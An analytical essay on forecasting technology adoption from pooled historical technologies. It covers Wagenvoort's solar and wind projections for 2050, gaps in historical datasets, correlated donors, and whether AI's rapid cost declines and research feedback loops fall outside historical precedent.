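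The ranges were still too narrow, especially at the top. Wagenvoort's correction keeps the median and multiplies the logarithmic distance of other values from it. Above the median, the multiplier is 1.93 for a technology at 5 percent of its ceiling, 2.72 at 10 percent, 3.58 at 25 percent and 1.73 at 50 percent. Below the median, he uses the square roots of these numbers. If the uncorrected model puts the 95th percentile at 1.5 times the median for a technology at 25 percent of its ceiling, the corrected value is 4.3 times the median. The thesis calls the original overconfidence mild, but a correction of this size is substantial.

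Simulated data that followed the model exactly needed almost no correction, so real data need it because real technologies do not quite follow the model. Wagenvoort fitted the correction to the same 120 technologies he tested it on. Leaving out one technology at a time hardly changed the correction, so no single technology has much influence on it. This check does not address survivorship bias, which affects all 120.

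### The results for 2050

| | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Useful energy in 2024 (PWh) | 1.9 | Just over 2 |
| Recent growth per year | About 30% | About 20% |
| Present share of the ceiling, median | 2.2% | 43% |
| Present share of the ceiling, 90% interval | 0.3% to 14% | 12% to 63% |
| Forecast for 2050, median (PWh) | About 80 | About 5 |
| Forecast for 2050, 90% interval (PWh) | 13 to 470 | 4 to 17 |

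The world generated 31 petawatt-hours (PWh), or 31,000 terawatt-hours, of electricity in 2024. The median solar forecast roughly equals all the useful energy the world consumes today, and is about ten times the typical figure of 7.7 PWh in the 1,837 scenarios that Wagenvoort took from the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The wind forecast is well below the typical scenario.

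These scenarios explore what policies could achieve, so the gap does not show that the IPCC made a bad forecast. Wagenvoort cites independent cost forecasts that support the contrast between solar and wind, with 2050 medians of $8 per megawatt-hour for solar and $35 for wind. Low costs make rapid growth more likely but don't determine how much electricity people will want.

### Why the solar interval is so wide

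The upper end of the solar interval is 36 times the lower end, compared with about four times for wind. Solar is still at an early stage, when it is hard to estimate the ceiling from growth. If its initial rate was 30 percent a year, it would now be growing at about 29 percent if it had reached 0.3 percent of its ceiling, and at about 28 percent if it had reached 2.2 percent. Wind, at 43 percent of its ceiling, would have lost more than half of its initial growth rate, and this visible slowdown narrows its forecast.

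Forecasting as far as 2050 makes the problem worse. At 30 percent a year, solar output would pass 80 PWh in about 14 years if nothing slowed it, so most of the simulated paths are near their ceilings by 2050, and the forecast is uncertain largely because the ceiling is. Dividing the 2024 output by the estimated shares of the ceiling reached that year gives ceilings between about 14 and 630 PWh, nearly the same range as the 2050 forecast.

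The solar record also changed the model's estimate of the ceiling very little. Under the prior, the median ceiling is about 60 times current use, with a 90 percent interval of 13 to 167 times. For solar, the final median is 45 times, and the interval of about 7 to 330 times is wider than under the prior, partly because of the correction for overconfidence. For wind, the median fell to 2.3 times. As Wagenvoort points out, the data ruled out slow growth for solar, but the median of 80 PWh in 2050 still depends a good deal on the ceiling he assumed at the start. He also estimates that solar is at an earlier stage than any at which he tested the model on the 120 technologies, though he ran separate tests on the past records of solar and wind.

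Outside information could narrow the range. The model does not include total energy demand, so its forecast for solar can reach 470 PWh, nearly six times today's useful energy consumption. Total energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1960, and at that rate it would reach about 130 PWh by 2050. Very cheap solar power might raise demand above that, but a forecaster has good reason to doubt the top of the interval.

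Wagenvoort also deals with the unknown ceiling by fixing it and asking whether a proposed path is feasible. The International Energy Agency's net-zero pathway has solar capacity rising from 2.2 terawatts in 2024 to 24.2 in 2050. The pathway is unlikely if the ceiling is below 25 terawatts, but solar meets it ahead of schedule if the ceiling is higher. Since 25 terawatts is at the low end of the ceilings that fit the data, he considers the pathway achievable. This conclusion is more robust than the median forecast because it doesn't require knowing where solar will level off.

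Pooling gave a range spanning a factor of 36 for solar, wider than the factor of about 25 between the fastest and slowest analogues chosen by judgement for direct air capture. But pooling let Wagenvoort attach probabilities to his range and test them. However, pooling treats all technologies equally, so it ignores what people know about a particular one, such as whether factories can mass-produce it. He reports that priors tailored to a technology or its stage of growth improve the forecasts, so combining pooling with judgement looks better than relying on either alone.

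### Forecasts of AI

Wagenvoort suggests applying his method to "different methods of AI", but he forecast only solar and wind. Appel and colleagues and Occhini and colleagues each compare AI with several older technologies, but neither group weights those technologies or combines their records into a projection, so there is no composite forecast to check against later data.

Anyone applying Wagenvoort's method to AI would have to change the prior for the ceiling. About 22 percent of American firms used AI by mid-2026, so that share can rise at most 4.5-fold. His standard prior puts the median ceiling at 60 times current use, but he recommends a separate prior for market shares, which cannot exceed 100 percent. For the share of firms, that limit would remove most of the uncertainty that makes the solar forecast so wide. It would not help with forecasts of the number of tasks that firms give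 to AI, which has no such limit.

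## What is missing for a composite forecast of AI?

People looking for a precedent for AI usually mention steam power, electricity, computers, the internet, nuclear weapons or aircraft. To use one of these as a donor, a forecaster would want an adoption series, a yearly record of cost or performance, a check for discontinuities, and a description of the technology's attributes. The table shows what the datasets hold for each of the six. For military aircraft, it includes a newer source, *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025), which records the adoption of 29 arms technologies by every state from 1816 to 2023.

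| Technology | Adoption | Cost or performance | Discontinuity | Attributes outside HATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam power | Steamships only (CHAT) | None among Farmer and Lafond's 66 series | No case study | Invention year, for ships |
| Electricity | Output in kilowatt-hours (CHAT) | Separate generating technologies (Farmer and Lafond); transmission (Koh and Magee) | No case study | Invention year; general-purpose label (CHAT) |
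| Computers | Personal computers, to 2003 (CHAT) | Cost per operation (Nordhaus); transistors, memory and disks (Farmer and Lafond) | No case study of hardware | Invention year; general-purpose label; patent centrality |
| Internet | Users, to 2003 (CHAT) | Capacity of optical links (Triulzi and Magee) | None over ten years in telecommunications (AI Impacts) | Invention year; general-purpose label |
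| Nuclear weapons | One series in Wagenvoort's pool | Explosive energy per kilogram (AI Impacts) | About 7,000 years | Type of measure (AI Impacts) |
| Aircraft | Airline traffic (CHAT); military aircraft by state (Hariri and Wingender) | Speed records, 1903–1976 (AI Impacts) | 19 years for speed; 351 for the first non-stop Atlantic flight | Type of measure (AI Impacts) |

HATCH's ten attributes probably cover something similar to most of the six, because its categories include energy supply, digital technology, transport, and space and defence. A forecaster could check its variable file for exact matches.

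Only the internet, nuclear weapons and aircraft have an entry in each of the first three columns, and the aircraft entries describe different machines. CHAT counts the passengers and freight carried by scheduled airlines, while the 19-year jump in speed came from an experimental jet. For steam power, the adoption series covers ships but not the engines used in mines and mills.

These gaps make it hard to link one kind of change to another. Falling prices will presumably speed up AI adoption, but a forecaster can estimate by how much only from technologies with records of both price and adoption. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* (2017) used 18 such American products: 15 household goods, one farm product and two hospital products. Earlier studies of why some products spread faster had used about 10 to 30 cases, because adoption data are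 hard to collect. All 18 products had passed 50 percent of their potential users, so the sample can't show whether rapid improvement revives adoption of a product that has stalled at 10 percent.

Collecting new data could close much of this gap. The adoption series already exist, but somebody would have to find prices for the same products in old catalogues and trade statistics. Sources for steam engines are likely to be scarcer.

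### Jobs, productivity and harm

A composite built from these datasets could project how many firms will use AI, but not how many people will lose their jobs. CHAT's seven non-technology columns cover population, GDP, primary and secondary school enrolment, private and public investment, and literacy, but not employment, wages, accidents or deaths.

GDP doesn't isolate one technology's effect on productivity, because many technologies spread through a country at once. Comin and Mestieri date electricity to 1882 and the car to 1885. A forecaster who used American GDP growth after each invention as its outcome would use almost the same figures twice and credit each technology with the other's effects.

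AI Impacts aimed to study socially important measures as well as technical ones, such as the share of the world's wealth held by a single entity. None of its 21 case studies measures that. Of its 38 trends, 30 describe products or physical parameters, such as the size of ships or the brightness of lamps. The exceptions include deaths from syphilis in the United States, which it followed from 1916 to 2015. Penicillin caused no discontinuity of more than ten years in that series. A celebrated invention may therefore leave little trace in the outcome people care about, but one disease is not enough to estimate how often that happens.

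Data collection could fill part of this gap. Censuses have counted occupations for more than a century, so a compiler could add employment figures to adoption data. Estimating how much of a change was due to one technology would still take a separate study each time. The arms data may be the best model for collecting data on harm, because they cover every state over two centuries and researchers can link them to existing lists of wars.

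Even if the harm records of past technologies were complete, averaging them would give almost no information about the chance of a rare catastrophe from AI. No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since 1945, so a yearly series of deaths from such attacks would show zero for eight decades, although the risk was never zero. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025), a preprint by a computer scientist, similarly describes AI as predictable in its typical effects but with a small chance of extreme ones.

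### Attributes for weighting donors

Four attributes would be especially useful for weighting donors: how many industries a technology can serve, how much capital it needs, how strictly governments regulate it, and how much it relies on existing infrastructure.

CHAT's only code for generality is the general-purpose label on the three technologies that belong to no sector. HATCH has no code for generality, regulation or existing infrastructure. The closest it has to capital cost is the size and price of a single unit, which is missing for 581 of the 1,750 series that Greene and colleagues analysed. Patent data cover more technologies but describe them in less detail. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* gives a one-line description of function and underlying knowledge for the 50 largest, 20 fastest and 20 slowest of its 1,757 domains.

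The available attributes can change a forecast substantially. Greene and colleagues give the median growth constant k for each group of series, and the table converts it into the time a series takes to grow from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling.

| How the forecaster classifies AI | Median k | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Digital technology | 0.26 | 17 |
| Infrastructure | 0.08 | 55 |
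| Adopted by individuals | 0.22 | 20 |
| Adopted by firms | 0.16 | 27 |
| Adopted by both | 0.12 | 37 |
| Does not replace an older technology | 0.22 | 20 |
| Replaces an older technology | 0.13 | 34 |

AI fits several of these rows. It is digital, which suggests 17 years, but both individuals and firms adopt it, which suggests 37. A chatbot replaces a search engine for some purposes and replaces nothing for others. Two careful people could therefore classify AI differently and get forecasts that differ by a factor of two. Greene and colleagues had expected technologies to spread faster if they replace something or sell to both individuals and firms, but found that they spread more slowly. Their groups also overlap, so the rows don't show separate effects.

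This is probably the easiest gap to close. For most attributes, a small team could code the few dozen donors that matter for AI, with two people working independently to show where they disagree. Regulation is harder to code because it varies by country and changes over time. Greene and colleagues considered it infeasible to collect policy data for 5,990 series but thought the work might be worthwhile on a smaller scale. Better coding would still leave most of the uncertainty, since the attributes they did code explained less than a third of the variation in speed.

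### Few general-purpose technologies and old records

Makrehchi names steam engines, electricity and computing as the general-purpose technologies that AI might follow. Even counting the internet separately, there are four, so leaving each one out in turn and predicting it from the rest would give only four tests. A method that is right just under half the time would pass all four about one time in 20, so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the method is reliable.

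Historical datasets contain few technologies as broad as electricity. A forecaster could split these into parts, such as electric lighting, motors and trams, but the parts would not be independent cases, since all three depended on the same power stations. Adding narrower technologies would give the forecaster more cases, but the added cases would be less like AI.

The datasets are also out of date. CHAT ends in 2003, early in the internet's spread. For a country where a fifth of people were online in 1999, it covers only four later years, too few for a ten-year forecast of a technology that a fifth of people use now. The cost series end by 2013, and many of the chemical ones end around 1972. Both datasets largely or wholly omit smartphones, cloud computing and social media.

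Several groups are already working on adoption data. Tankwa and Vazquez Bassat merged 32 existing data projects into a collection that runs to 2022 and gives each technology's sector and the year and country of its invention. Kenny and Yang's extension of CHAT reaches about 2020, and Hariri and Wingender's arms data reach 2023. HATCH has had several releases since 2023, and Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking plans a public resource that will include AI tools. Cost data look harder to update. Farmer and Lafond used what was available in the literature, and one-off compilations such as the Boston Consulting Group's book have no office publishing new figures each year.

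### Donors with shared causes

The cost data also include donors that share a boom, as computers and the internet do. Two of the five fastest series, transistors and memory chips, share a cause because memory chips consist largely of transistors. Hard disks store data magnetically, and Farmer and Lafond point out that their progress depends on separate physics but is still tightly coupled to progress in chips, since computers need storage.

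A standard formula shows how much this matters. If the outcomes of n donors all have the same variance, and every pair has correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent donors. Five donors with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7 independent ones. The effect is larger for big pools. With a correlation of only 0.1, Wagenvoort's 120 technologies would be worth about nine, and no number of further donors could raise the figure above ten.

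Nobody knows how strongly the growth of different technologies is correlated. Greene and colleagues treat each technology as independent, while acknowledging that the growth of one may affect another. This probably makes the forecast's range too narrow. A pool of analogues can also overweight one trend without anyone noticing. If a forecaster includes personal computers, the internet, mobile phones, memory chips and electricity, the spread of cheap electronics is counted four times and electricity once.

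Dataset compilers could reduce the problem by listing, for each technology, the others it cannot work without. A forecaster could then give each connected group a single share of the weight. Patent citations might help identify the links, since they show which domains build on which. The list would cover inputs but miss wider causes, such as the growth of world trade, that advance many technologies together.

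### When AI lies outside the donors' range

AI falls outside the range of historical precedent most clearly on price. The table below extends several yearly rates over five years to show how quickly the differences grow. The AI rates come from estimates by Zhu, Gundlach and colleagues, and Epoch AI.

| Series | Yearly fall in cost | Times cheaper after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 12 |
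| Hard disks | 44% | 18 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 67 |
| AI, price per token across the market (Zhu) | 40% | 13 |
| AI, cost of a run at a fixed science score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 81% | 4,200 |
| AI, price per token at GPT-4's level on science questions (Epoch AI) | 97.5% | 100 million |

A composite could match Zhu's series but not the other two. If a forecaster fits a composite to the rate of 81 percent, all the weight goes to DNA sequencing, the closest donor. The composite is then a single analogue with 13 years of data, and its projected cost after five years is 63 times higher than AI's own trend implies.

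Kellogg and colleagues provide a way to think about the size of this error. Their argument requires overlap, which means that the target's characteristics must lie within the range of the donors'. When they do not, the extrapolation bias is at most

c × distance between the target and the weighted donors

where c is the most the outcome can change for each unit of change in the characteristic. In logarithms, AI's cost falls by 1.67 a year and that of DNA sequencing by 0.84, a distance of 0.83. If AI's whole lead persists, c is 1 for each year of the forecast, and the projection is 63 times too high after five years. If half of the lead persists, it is 8 times too high. The donors can't supply c for this region, because none of them has been there.

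The comparison is a little unfair to the donor technologies. Gundlach and colleagues' data cover 19 months, while the figure for DNA sequencing is an average over 13 years, and its yearly changes varied enormously. If those changes were independent and normally distributed, DNA sequencing would have matched AI's 81 percent rate in about one 19-month period in ten, so AI may be in a fast stretch. A fast stretch is unlikely to explain the 97.5 percent rate, which sequencing would reach in about one year in 3,000 under the same assumptions.

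AI adoption by American firms is fast but has precedents. The latest Census figures imply a k of about 0.38 if every firm eventually uses AI, and about 0.6 if adoption levels off at 40 percent of firms. The digital technologies in HATCH have k values from 0.11 to 0.95, with the middle half between 0.21 and 0.35.

The upper limit of that range is partly artificial because Greene and colleagues discarded every series with a k above 1 as implausible. This excluded any technology that went from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling in under 4.4 years. Some of those series were surely bad fits, but a forecaster who wants to know whether AI could spread that fast should examine each one in the unfiltered data, which requires no new data collection. For prices, more data might help if it included another technology that became cheaper as quickly as AI, but a search of the obvious places has found only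 one that comes close, DNA sequencing.

### Can past technologies represent AI at all?

Makrehchi compares AI's risks to those of nuclear technology, its economic effects to those of the Industrial Revolution, and its spread to that of personal computers, the internet and mobile phones in sequence. On this view, the right pool of donors depends on the outcome being forecast. The datasets are most useful for the comparison of spread, for which they have adoption and price records, and nearly useless for the nuclear comparison. Makrehchi also notes a weakness in the nuclear comparison, since nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants while a released AI model costs almost nothing to copy.

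Some good evidence supports the view that AI will follow earlier general-purpose technologies. AI performance has followed scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's results and the computing power and data that went into it. Progress still tracks investment and is still limited by chips, energy and engineering. Makrehchi lists seven great disruptions, from the invention of writing to the internet, and argues that societies eventually absorbed each one.

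The scaling laws are weaker support for using donors than they appear. They show that AI's progress is predictable from its inputs, but those inputs have grown far faster than the inputs of most past industries, so AI can be predictable from its own record and still fall outside the range of past technologies. The list of seven is small and hand-picked, and it includes the Black Death, which is not a technology. If each such event had a 35 percent chance of causing a permanent break, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the seven caused one. And if AI is the fourth stage of a single computing revolution, the first three stages should be counted together as one precedent.

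Those who think AI differs in kind from earlier technologies emphasise its potential to do AI research. People invented every improvement to the steam engine, but an AI system that can do AI research could improve its successor, which would then do the research better still. The pace of progress would then depend on how capable AI already is. No series in the donor pool contains this kind of feedback loop at full strength, so no weighting of those series could project it.

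One reply is that weaker feedback loops are common in the historical record. Steam engines pumped water out of the coal mines that fuelled them, and engineers have long used computers to design chips. Nordhaus's series for computing already includes any acceleration that resulted. A second reply is that bottlenecks limit the speedup. If AI does a share s of the research instantly and people must do the rest at their old speed, research speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − s), which is 2 when s is 50 percent and 10 when s is 90 percent. Experiments that need scarce chips limit the speedup in the same way.

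I find the bottleneck reply stronger, but it holds only while a substantial share of the work remains unautomated. As the automated share s approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. The dispute therefore depends on how small the unautomated share can get, and data on steam engines and telephones provide no information about that.

Makrehchi proposes five tests for telling which path AI is on. Two bear directly on a composite forecast: whether simple scaling models continue to predict performance, and whether systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. The first test can miss a shift to faster growth for a long time. For example, a measure growing exponentially at 10 percent a year and one following the hyperbola 1 / (1 − t/10), with t in years, start at the same pace, so early data may not distinguish them even though the hyperbola speeds up as it rises.

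| Year | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10.00 |

After two years the gap between the two records is 2 percent, well within the measurement error of any AI series. A composite of steadily improving donors would fit both records equally well, but its forecast for one of them would be wrong by a factor of four in year 9.

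The second test checks for the cause directly, so it could give an earlier warning, but Makrehchi sets no threshold for a "material" improvement. The test also needs figures that more historical data can't replace. AI developers would have to publish regular figures on how much of their research AI does, how long that research takes, and how much of the remaining time is spent waiting for chips or people.
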